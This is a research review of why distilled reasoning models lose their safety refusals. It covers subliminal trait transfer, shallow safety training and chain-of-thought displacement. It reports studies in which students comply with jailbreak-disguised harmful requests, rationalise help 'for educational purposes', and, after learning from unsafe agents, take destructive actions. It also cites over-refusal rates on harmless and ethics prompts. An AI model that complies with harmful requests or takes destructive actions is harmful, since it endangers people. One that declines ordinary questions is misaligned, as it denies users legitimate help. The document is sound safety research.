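*DeepSeek-R1* includes three sample traces. The mathematics trace starts with an attempt to solve a problem, and the code trace starts with the need to create a Python class. The general trace, a reply to someone who wants a short poem, starts with "I need to help the user". In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, the openings that led students to refuse all mentioned a request or the person asking, while those that led to compliance presented a problem to work on.

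The students may have learned two styles of thinking. In the problem-solving style, which fills about 94% of the tokens, the model always tries to produce a solution. In the user-focused style, it at least considers who is asking, and any reasoned refusals in the data would have been in this style. A harmful request that happens to trigger the problem-solving style would then get a solution. Three printed examples and 28 tested openings are weak evidence for this explanation, but it would be easy to test on a student trained only on mathematics and code. If this explanation is right, that student should refuse less often than DeepSeek's students after an opening that mentions the user.

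### Trace sets that anyone can search

The second premise is better supported for students whose developers published the traces. The s1.1 models learned from s1K, a set of 1,000 questions, mostly mathematics with some science and other exam-style problems. The third OpenThoughts set has about 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. Neither set has anything comparable to DeepSeek's 177,812 general examples, so neither has an obvious source of refusals. *OpenThoughts* partly attributes OpenThinker3's poor safety score to the lack of safety data.

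These sets also separate the effect of the teacher's safety training from the effect of the prompts, which DeepSeek's data does not. The traces for s1.1 came from the finished R1, after its safety training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, R1 refused nearly all of StrongREJECT's plain harmful requests, but the s1.1-32B student refused only about half. R1 could refuse such requests, but the questions in s1K gave it nothing to refuse. This supports the earlier point about DeepSeek's order of training, that whether a teacher's refusals get into the traces depends on the prompts.

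A careful search of these sets would have to start with the questions, because searching the traces for phrases such as "I cannot" would mostly turn up remarks like "I cannot simplify this further". A classifier could pick out questions that a chat model might refuse, and a reviewer could then read how the teacher answered them. The reviewer should look for help as well as refusals. A large science set might include a few questions about toxic compounds, and a large code set a few about security tools. If the teacher answered them fully, those traces would train the student to comply with requests that sound dangerous. They would probably be too rare to matter much, but they would make the data slightly harmful to safety rather than neutral.

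### What absence cannot explain

OpenThinker-7B began as a chat model that refused 95% of StrongREJECT requests, and after distillation it refused 37%. A lack of refusals in the training traces can explain why a student doesn't learn to refuse, but it can't by itself explain why this model refused less than before. Something in the training must have changed its behaviour.

Even if the training traces contained no safety data, that would not show what happened to OpenThinker-7B's refusal mechanism. If adding safety traces would have kept the model's refusals intact, then leaving those traces out was a mistake, and a developer has good reason to correct it. But this would be true whether the mathematics traces had destroyed the basis of refusal or only stopped it from controlling the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on reasoning and neglected safety, but their main claim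 is that the safety mechanism survived and reasoning masked it.

The amount of safety lost also varies in ways that a lack of refusals in the traces doesn't predict. On HarmBench, each new generation of OpenThinker 7B students gave more harmful answers than the one before. The developers built all three training sets to teach reasoning, and there is no sign that the first contained refusals that the later ones lacked. However, the sets grew from about 114,000 examples to 1.2 million. A steady decline in safety with more training would fit some kind of forgetting better than a simple lack of refusals in the data, although the teachers and the mix of questions also changed.

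The explanation that refusals were missing from the training traces fits best for the five DeepSeek students that began as pretrained models. These students had little or no safety training, while their chat counterparts did have it, and that difference is enough to account for much of the gap between them. If this explanation is right, each student should refuse about as often as its starting model did. If a student refused much less often, something besides missing data would have to be contributing.

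## Can a student take over its teacher's refusals?

A student could learn to refuse harmful requests by training on traces in which its teacher refuses them. It might also learn this from traces that contain no refusals, such as solutions to mathematics problems, if the teacher's general tendency to refuse affects everything it writes.

Trace sets such as s1K contain almost no demonstrations of refusal. If mathematics traces could pass on a teacher's tendency to refuse, a developer could still get a safer student just by choosing a safer teacher. The evidence suggests that some dispositions do pass to students this way, but that refusal passes weakly, if at all, between unrelated models. Training on demonstrations of refusal works much better for plain harmful requests, although R1's own refusals have a flaw that leaves students vulnerable to disguised ones.

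### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment is simple, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated it as follows:

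1. Give a teacher a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. Discard malformed continuations and any that refer to the trait, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a student on them, starting from the same model as the teacher.
5. Train a control student on numbers from the same model without the trait, and ask both students neutral questions such as what their favourite animal is.

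The original work also used code and chains of thought instead of numbers, and tested for misalignment as well as animal preferences. The replication confirmed the effect for animals and found a larger one for politicians. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on the control numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. A simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers written by a teacher with a trait from the control numbers. Searching a set of traces for refusals therefore can't rule out that training on them would pass on a disposition.

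### Why a shared starting model matters

According to *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer mostly when the teacher and student came from the same initial model. A short calculation following Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument shows why.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. For a prompt $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by

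$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\, \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompt is about. But the calculation covers only one small step, and the overlap may be tiny, so the calculation doesn't show that a student will acquire the trait to a noticeable degree.

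The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The gap between the two models' outputs then reflects everything that differs between them, and $\Delta$ has no particular meaning in the student's weights. Transfer could still happen, but this argument is no longer a reason to expect it.

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base but trained the students from much smaller Qwen and Llama models. It also sampled the reasoning traces used to train the students before R1 had its safety training, so much of R1's tendency to refuse may not have existed yet.

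The s1.1 models are a fairer test because their traces came from the finished R1, yet s1.1-32B still lost about half of its starting model's refusals. Any tendency to refuse that R1's traces carried wasn't enough to prevent that loss.

### How general the effect is

Two papers show that subliminal learning is common between copies of the same model but unpredictable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested five models with several kinds of text, including chains of thought for school mathematics and Python code. Students often gained traits similar to their teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher had them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight further tasks, but in one of them, summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost completely while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

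Some models seem to show little or no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost none in Ministral 8B. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found none in Llama 3.1, although *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports a common pattern across five models, including a Llama 3.1 model.

The training method matters too. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning peaked when this addition was of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed it, compared with 8.9%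 before training.

*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't mention LoRA in its training settings for the students. DeepSeek probably trained all the students' weights, which would be another reason to doubt that they acquired R1's disposition subliminally.

### Varying the teacher's tendency to refuse

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, address the question more directly than the work on animal preferences does. They artificially weakened a chat model's refusals, to five different degrees, and had each version answer the same 1,000 or so harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on each set of answers and tested it on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The table gives harmful-compliance rates for all but the mildest degree of weakening, which changed little.

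| Weakening of the teacher | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Second degree | 23% | 12% | 14% | 1% |
| Third degree | 59% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| Fourth degree | 83% | 41% | 94% | 25% |
| Fifth degree | 92% | 60% | 97% | 33% |

The Qwen student took on up to 61% of its teacher's increase in harmful compliance. The Llama student barely changed until its teacher complied with nearly everything. No student saw a harmful request in training, so a teacher's tendency to refuse or comply can evidently pass to its student through harmless text, at least when both are copies of the same model.

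The study tested only the loss of refusals. No teacher refused much more often than its student initially did, so the results don't show that a safe teacher can make a student safer. The study also didn't include a teacher altered equally strongly in some unrelated way, so part of the effect could come from training on slightly abnormal text. The prompts were general, and a teacher that is less inclined to refuse may give fewer warnings in ordinary answers, which a student could imitate directly, though it would have less opportunity to do so with mathematics prompts.

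Other traits can make a student less safe without affecting refusals much. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a teacher told to be evil generated only numbers. Training on enough of them raised a student's rate of unsafe answers from 2.0% to 33.7%, but hardly changed how likely it was to begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that students of unsafe agents became more likely to take destructive actions in ambiguous situations but still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions.

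### Transfer between model families

Tang and Yen's experiment is the most relevant to DeepSeek's students, because its teachers and students came from different pretrained models. The researchers made two altered versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harm to people for a business goal. Both versions and the original answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained three chat models on the answers.

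On ManagerBench, a model must choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm to people. The table shows how often each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

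All three students shifted in the same direction as their teachers. When Tang and Yen retrained two of them with different random seeds, the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions stayed between about 17 and 28 points. With teachers based on Mistral Small, the effect was weaker, and Granite showed almost no difference.

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, and the mechanism may differ from the one in the calculation above. Ministral 8B hardly responded to number sequences from a copy of itself but did respond to a Qwen teacher's worked answers. Any language model can interpret the wording and emphasis in worked answers, whereas random numbers carry little information for a model with different weights.

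Part of the signal was in the about 2% of answer positions where the two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap by 59% in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. A gap also remained after another model paraphrased all the answers, so replacing a teacher's exact wording does not reliably remove its influence.

None of this shows that a student can take on refusals from a teacher in another model family. The altered teachers complied with harmful requests about equally often, and their students showed no consistent difference in compliance. But on SORRY-Bench, the three Qwen teachers complied with an average of 30.4% of harmful requests, compared with 55.3% for the three Mistral teachers. Averaging Tang and Yen's results for each student over the three versions of its teacher gives a rough test of whether this difference carried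 over to the students.

| Compliance on SORRY-Bench | Before training | After Qwen teachers' answers | After Mistral teachers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 68.0% | 58.0% | 67.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 32.7% | 23.2% | 26.7% |

The teachers differed by 25 points, while the students differed by about 1, 10 and 4 points. On HarmBench, the teachers differed by about 16 points, and Granite's small difference was in the opposite direction. The two teacher families also write differently and may not have answered exactly the same questions, so even Ministral's 10-point difference may not come from the teachers' refusals. If the tendency to refuse passes between families through science and mathematics, the effect is probably modest and uneven.

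Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose by about 10 points whichever model family its teacher came from. The Qwen teachers complied less often than Qwen2.5-7B did before distillation, so it can't have copied the increase from them.

### What happened when students trained on R1's refusals

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested demonstration directly in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the Chinese tests.) They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses, and used a safety classifier, ReasoningShield, to check both the reasoning and the answers. They then fine-tuned three of DeepSeek's students and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 responses that the classifier rated safe, plus 100 answers to harmless prompts.

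The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 50 requests from AdvBench, first in plain form and then disguised by PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. "Default" means R1's ordinary safe traces, and "improved" means traces that R1 wrote under stricter instructions.

| Model | Plain: before | Plain: default | Plain: improved | Disguised: before | Disguised: default | Disguised: improved |
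|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student | 60% | 20% | 4% | 66% | 54% | 12% |
| 8B student | 46% | 10% | 0% | 82% | 58% | 14% |
| 32B student | 36% | 4% | 0% | 64% | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 8% | 0% | 92% | 90% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distilling R1's safe responses directly fails to improve safety significantly. This is fair for disguised requests but too pessimistic for plain ones. Training on the default traces cut the three DeepSeek students' average rate of unsafe answers to plain requests from 47% to 11%, a drop too large for sampling error to explain, even with only 50 requests. R1's written refusals therefore largely transferred, and DeepSeek's students would probably have refused more plain requests if their original training had included enough such refusals.

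### Five flaws in R1's safe traces

To explain the remaining harmful answers, the researchers read R1's traces and identified five risky patterns.

| Pattern | What happens in the trace |
|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The reasoning never recognises that the request is harmful |
| Strong vacillation | The reasoning weighs up whether to fulfil the harmful request itself |
| Weak vacillation | The reasoning rejects the harmful request but hesitates over a harmless-looking part of the prompt, such as playing a character |
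| Harmful additions | The reasoning includes details that would help someone cause harm |
| Inconsistency | The answer contradicts the reasoning, for example by helping after a decision to refuse |

OpenAI's o3 labeled the traces before and after the classifier filtered them. Filtering made most patterns much rarer, but the share of traces with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%, so these traces passed the classifier at twice the overall rate. The classifier was unlikely to reject traces for this pattern, because wondering whether to play a character isn't harmful in itself.

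The researchers then trained the 7B student on three sets of 250 filtered traces. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation didn't reduce the rate of harmful answers. Removing weak vacillation as well reduced it from 45% to 21%. This is good evidence that weak vacillation matters, although the traces without it may also have come from prompts that were easier to refuse.

One possible reason is that the student learns R1's hesitation more reliably than the refusal that follows. R1 considers playing the character and still refuses, but a smaller model that considers it may go on to comply. Plain requests have no character to play, which would explain why the default traces worked so much better on them.

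Filtering out all five patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers instead instructed R1 to assess the risks first, refuse a harmful request immediately in both the reasoning and the answer, and not look for other ways to fulfil it. Across the four models, harmful answers to disguised requests fell from 63% with the default traces to 13% with the improved ones. A simpler instruction to watch for risks reduced them to 26%. The improved traces also raised average over-refusal on XSTest from about 2% to 7.5%.

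R1's weights were the same throughout, so these differences came from what it wrote. The choice of teacher mattered less than the instructions. Replacing R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the 7B student's average rate over plain and disguised requests from 38.0% to 30.0% with default traces, but raised it from 6.7% to 14.7% with improved ones. Changing the instructions lowered the rate by 31 points with R1 as the teacher and by 15 with Gemini.

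Training DeepSeek's students on responses with an empty thinking section and a fixed refusal did little to make them safer. The 7B student's rate on plain requests was 62%, compared with 60% before, and the 8B and 32B students improved by only 14 and 10 points. This supports the earlier suggestion that DeepSeek's data could have contained stock refusals without teaching the students to refuse after thinking. Qwen3-14B's rate on disguised requests, however, fell from 92% to 2%. Its developers had already trained it to treat an empty thinking section as a separate mode, so it may have learned to skip the thinking.

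### The case of Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B seems to have taken over its teacher's refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Qwen distilled it from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 without giving it any reinforcement learning, and that it tends to refuse more than DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students. Its teacher had been through the full training process, including a general reinforcement learning stage that covered more than 20 kinds of task, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

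Qwen3-8B could have learned to refuse in several ways. It first trained on text from larger Qwen3 models, which may have included refusals. It then generated its own responses and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. If the prompts included harmful requests, this second step would have directly taught it which ones the teacher would refuse. It may also have learned to refuse during pretraining, before it had a teacher.

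Training a student to match its teacher's probabilities can pass on a disposition even without harmful prompts. In a version of Tang and Yen's experiment, students wrote their own answers to knowledge questions and the teachers only scored them. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm in business dilemmas 7 to 9 points more often than students of the harm-accepting one. The difference was smaller than when students trained on answers the teachers had written.

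Any habit of refusal that Qwen3-14B learned from its teachers was mostly limited to harmful requests stated plainly. Before the extra safety training, it gave harmful answers to only 4% of these requests but to 92% of disguised ones. The 92% rate was higher than that of any of the three DeepSeek students tested alongside it.

The same difficulty arises with the opening sentences that had similar effects in two of DeepSeek's students. Both students could have inherited the associations from R1, but they also trained on the same examples, which could explain the similarity.

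### An experiment that could separate the two

No published study seems to have varied a reasoning model's refusals and then distilled it into a student from another family while holding the prompts fixed. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Prepare two versions of one reasoning model that are equally good at mathematics and code, one with thorough safety training and one with little.
2. Have both solve the same problems, and keep only those that both solve correctly.
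3. Collect written refusals of the same harmful requests from both, instructing the less safe version to refuse where necessary.
4. Build four training sets, using each teacher's reasoning traces with and without its refusals.
5. Fine-tune all the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5-14B and its chat version on each set, with several random seeds. Do the same with the teacher's own pretrained model, to check that the experiment can detect transfer where theory predicts it.

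If a teacher's disposition to refuse carries over to its students, the safer teacher's students should refuse more even when the traces contain only mathematics and code. If students learn to refuse only from demonstrations, the two teachers' students should refuse about equally often when trained on the same type of data, and adding refusals to that data should increase refusals with either teacher. Testing the chat version of the student would also show how many refusals it loses when its teacher is safe.

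The test would need about 390 requests, more than the 313 in StrongREJECT, to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two students, and about 1,570 to detect a 5-point difference. These figures assume one answer per request and rates near 50%.

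## Does reasoning training overwrite refusals?

The OpenThinker and s1.1 students lost about half or more of their refusals after training on text that had almost nothing to do with harmful requests. Overwriting could explain this, since the training that improved their mathematics may have changed the same weights that produced refusals. Harmless training weakened refusals in chat models well before reasoning models existed, and a newer comparison suggests that long traces weaken them more than short answers to the same problems. But fewer refusals don't by themselves prove overwriting, because the chain-of-thought format can also stop a student from reaching a refusal that its weights could still produce.

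### How harmless data can weaken refusals

The side effect is visible in a single training step. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$, and let $r$ be a refusal of some harmful request. A step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the loss on the refusal by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(r) \approx -\eta\, g(z) \cdot g(r)$$

A training step on a reasoning trace makes a refusal more likely if the gradients for the trace and the refusal point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposing directions. There is no obvious reason for a mathematics trace to favour either outcome. But a safety-trained model already gives refusals a high probability, so a disturbance has more room to lower it than to raise it, and training on traces without refusals never corrects the drop. DeepSeek's training settings imply about 25,000 to 38,000 such steps per student model.

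This only matters if mathematics and refusals share weights. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found signs that they do in *When Thinking Backfires*. When the researchers switched off the neurons most strongly associated with refusals, harmful answers rose by 13.26 percentage points on average, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.19 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2.19 points and accuracy by 7.32. The overlap may not be specific to mathematics, though, since the model could use the same neurons for most of what it does.

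Yan and colleagues also followed four models during training on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They measured how much activations shrank on harmful requests ($\delta_s$) and grew on mathematics ($\delta_m$), and combined the two:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_s\,\delta_m}{\delta_s + \delta_m}$$

This score is high only when both changes are large, as they should be if mathematics is taking over capacity that refusals used. The score's correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65 in the refusal-related neurons, compared with 0.06 in random neurons. This is consistent with overwriting, but I wouldn't put much weight on it, because each correlation was calculated from only a handful of checkpoints and the correlation for one of the four models was only 0.30.

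### Earlier results from chat models

Qi and colleagues documented the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on ordinary instruction data, then tested them on 330 harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst harmfulness score.

| Harmless training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
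|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Safety losses were consistently among the largest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. On AIR-Bench, DeepSeek's distilled 70B model similarly lost the most safety in categories such as security risks, but it became safer on hate. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the safety losses worse, but extra passes over the data did not always.

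He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which harmless examples cause the damage. They ranked examples by predicted damage to safety, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 at a time, and tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests. The harmful-compliance rate rose from 0% to 13.0% with 100 random Alpaca examples. It rose to 71.0% with the 100 examples that one ranking method picked as most damaging, slightly above the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. The 100 examples that a second method ranked lowest raised it to only 3.8%.

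In He and colleagues' study, the most damaging examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics, and random mathematics examples did more damage than random examples from general instruction sets. This could matter for reasoning distillation, since most traces are step-by-step mathematics, but the finding doesn't hold everywhere. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on GSM8K in 2024, its harmful-compliance rate rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%, while conversation summaries raised it to 23.4%. Results from He and colleagues' random samples also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points across five training runs. Mathematics is therefore not reliably damaging. The form of the answers may matter more than their subject, and GSM8K's solutions are short.

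### Shallow safety training

Qi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why a little fine-tuning can weaken refusals so much. In the two chat models they studied, safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of answers, so changing those tokens later is enough to undo much of its effect.

They tested this by fine-tuning with a loss that protects the opening. At each position $t$, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by

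$$w_t = 2\sigma(-\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta_t$ is how far the log-probability of the training token has risen above its original value, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the protection. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model moves. After a rise of 2, which is roughly a sevenfold increase in probability, the weight is about 0.04 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.90 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so training could change the body of the answer freely but not its opening.

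| Harmless data used to train Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful compliance, ordinary training | Harmful compliance, opening protected |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The protected models learned the first two tasks almost as well as before but lost somewhat more accuracy in mathematics (37.4% instead of 41.7%). Most of the safety loss in this model therefore came from changes to the opening of its responses. Gemma, the other model tested, lost almost no safety even with ordinary training, so chat models differ in how fragile their refusals are.

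Safety training can also cover later parts of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer, and this version lost less safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference training with the standard form in three models. The staged form suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total over the first 128 tokens, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100. However, a reasoning student's chain of thought often continues long past token 128.

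### What a chain of thought displaces

Reasoning distillation changes the start of the response, which shallow safety training relies on. Every trace opens with the thinking marker, so the student learns to begin every response that way and almost never starts with "I cannot". It can still refuse later in the response, but safety training had much less effect there.

The chance of a refusal now depends on which chain $c$ the student happens to write:

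$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c)$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a student model refuses 95% of the time after a chain of thought that considers the user's purpose, and 10% of the time after one that treats the request as a problem to solve. If training makes 60% of its chains the second kind, it refuses 44% of the time, even though its response to each kind of chain may not have changed. Training would then have displaced the refusal rather than overwritten its basis, but the drop in refusals would look the same in either case.

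Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for displacement. They lowered the limit on the chain of thought from 1,024 tokens to single digits in distilled DeepSeek models of three sizes. As the limit tightened, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell almost steadily, and it was lowest with no chain of thought. On the disguised requests of WildJailbreak, harmful compliance stayed high until the chain was shorter than about 32 tokens, then dropped sharply.

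Yan and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Across four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 7–15% of answers were harmful with thinking off and 14–23% with it on. Turning thinking on added 6 to 15 percentage points without changing the weights, so overwriting can't explain that difference.

DeepSeek's 70B student kept most of its refusals despite using the same format as the smaller students, which shows that displacement isn't inevitable. The format removes a model's easiest way to refuse, so the model needs another way to do it.

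### Long traces and short answers to the same problems

Any further training might weaken refusals, so comparing a model trained on traces with one given no further training can't show whether the traces matter. Yan and colleagues therefore included a copying task that used the same mathematics text but asked the model only to repeat information from it. Training on the copying task lowered harmful compliance by 0.05 points, while training on the reasoning version raised it by 5.27. Exposure to mathematics text alone therefore doesn't seem to weaken refusals.

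In the main experiment, GSM8K training raised harmful compliance by an average of 4.96 points across eight chat models, but it changed by less than one point in four of them and rose by 14.18 in Mixtral. Training on two other mathematics sets, MATH401 and MATH500, raised it by less than one point on average. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to difficulty. I doubt this because MATH500's competition problems are usually harder than GSM8K's. GSM8K is also by far the largest of the three sets, so the amount of training is at least as good an explanation.

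Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran the most direct test of long traces:

1. They collected correct traces from Qwen3-32B for 20,480 mathematics problems.
2. They made a second version of the data by deleting the thinking section and keeping the worked solution and answer.
3. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on each version, two from Qwen3 and one from InternLM2.5, for the same number of steps.
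4. They tested all the models on harmful requests.

Training on full traces, which include the thinking section, substantially raised harmful compliance in all three models, while training on short solutions without it raised compliance much less. The researchers searched the responses for phrases that rationalise helping, such as "for educational purposes". These appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 67.3% after training on full traces. Across checkpoints of the full-trace models, the share of responses containing these phrases rose with harmful compliance (correlation 0.979).

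This is good evidence that the thinking text has an effect that the mathematics alone does not. Ren and colleagues suggest that it teaches persistence, so the model learns to look for ways around obstacles and treats a refusal as one of them. But the full traces also contain far more text, so the two groups received different amounts of training even though they had the same number of steps. A phrase search is also more likely to find a match in a longer response, which could inflate the 67.3%.

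The result matters for DeepSeek's students because Ren and colleagues also began with pretrained models. Those models often gave short refusals before any fine-tuning, and training on the traces made them less likely to do so. So five of DeepSeek's six students could have lost refusals during distillation even though they had never had safety training.

A model can also become less safe without getting worse overall. After training on full traces, both Qwen models were less safe but followed instructions slightly better (up from 64.2% to 68.9% for the 14B model). In the OpenThinker and s1.1 students, refusals and instruction-following both fell.

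The style of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit a set of longer GSM8K traces into two versions, one containing mental shortcuts, such as seeking easy confirmation of a first guess or only partly following the instructions, and one with these removed. The version with shortcuts raised harmful compliance by an average of about 15 points across the eight models. The version without them raised it by about 2 points on average and lowered it in five models. The traces were of similar length, so length alone can't explain the difference. However, shortcuts don't easily explain why models distilled from R1 also lost many refusals, since R1's traces are known for checking and rechecking.

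### A thousand traces and 800,000

If refusals declined steadily with training, DeepSeek's students should have lost far more of them than the s1.1 models did. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4.3 billion tokens per pass. Even if the thousand traces for s1.1 averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 10 million tokens per pass, less than 1/400 of DeepSeek's amount.

The two 32B students that Zhao and colleagues tested are a fairer comparison because both started from the same chat model. OpenThinker-32B was trained on about 114,000 traces, more than a hundred times as many as s1.1-32B, but its refusal rate was only about 3 points lower, which is within sampling error. DeepSeek's 70B student was trained on the most data of the three, and its refusal rate fell the least.

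Most of the damage to these chat models therefore seems to occur early. That fits a change of format better than a gradual erosion of weights, because a model can learn a new format from a few hundred examples. Further erosion is still possible, since later OpenThinker 7B students became steadily less safe as their training sets grew.

The number of examples is a poor measure of dose. Ren and colleagues found that 2,500 problems seen eight times taught a model more mathematics than 20,000 seen once, with the same number of updates. In He and colleagues' experiments, one pass over the whole Alpaca dataset raised harmful compliance to 34.6%, and 100 chosen examples from it did about twice as much damage. The learning rate matters too. DeepSeek trained its 70B student at 0.00002, the rate recommended for Llama-2 in the 2023 study, and its 8B student at 0.00005, the rate that study used to show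 the effects of more aggressive training. This makes it more plausible that the lower rate protected the 70B student, although its larger size could have done so too.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* uses KL divergence to measure how far each 1.5B reasoning model's responses are from those of a chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On ethics questions, the distance was 410 for s1.1-1.5B and 27 for DeepSeek's student. The gap was smaller on prompts that invite toxic text, at 474 for s1.1-1.5B and 357 for DeepSeek's student. Again, the model with less reasoning training, s1.1-1.5B, differed more from the chat model.

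These distances are summed over whole responses, so they grow with length. A difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 400 over 4,000 tokens, so a model that writes long responses will look very far from its chat counterpart. DeepSeek's student also wasn't trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so its figure measures how different the two models are rather than how far training moved it.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

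A model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics has no teacher's text to imitate. If models trained this way also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, copying a teacher can't be the whole cause of the lost refusals.

Yong and Bach list two models in their study as trained only by reinforcement learning: UniReason, which was trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems, and Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning. Both complied with most harmful requests, but their starting models weaken this as evidence that reasoning training overwrites refusals. Nvidia started with DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had already been trained on DeepSeek's traces. UniReason appears to have started from the pretrained Qwen3-14B, which had no training on teacher traces but also no safety training to lose. Some of UniReason's regression may still be real, since Ren and colleagues found that pretrained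 Qwen3 models often refuse.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards maintains safety guardrails. This is plausible because the model trains on text to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so its weights may need to change less, and many recipes add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. But rewarding correct mathematics doesn't reward refusals, so the protection is indirect. This suggests that reinforcement learning can leave refusals intact but doesn't guarantee it.

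### Comparing the three training routes

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026) compares three ways to train a reasoning model: supervised fine-tuning on traces, reinforcement learning and distillation. The table gives averages for each group of models.

| Measure | Chat models | Supervised (s1.1) | Reinforcement learning | Distillation (DeepSeek's students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 41.93% | 31.37% | 20.28% |
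| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 4.46% | 14.40% | 10.50% |
| Ordinary ethics questions declined | 0.52% | 82.73% | 15.77% | 32.00% |
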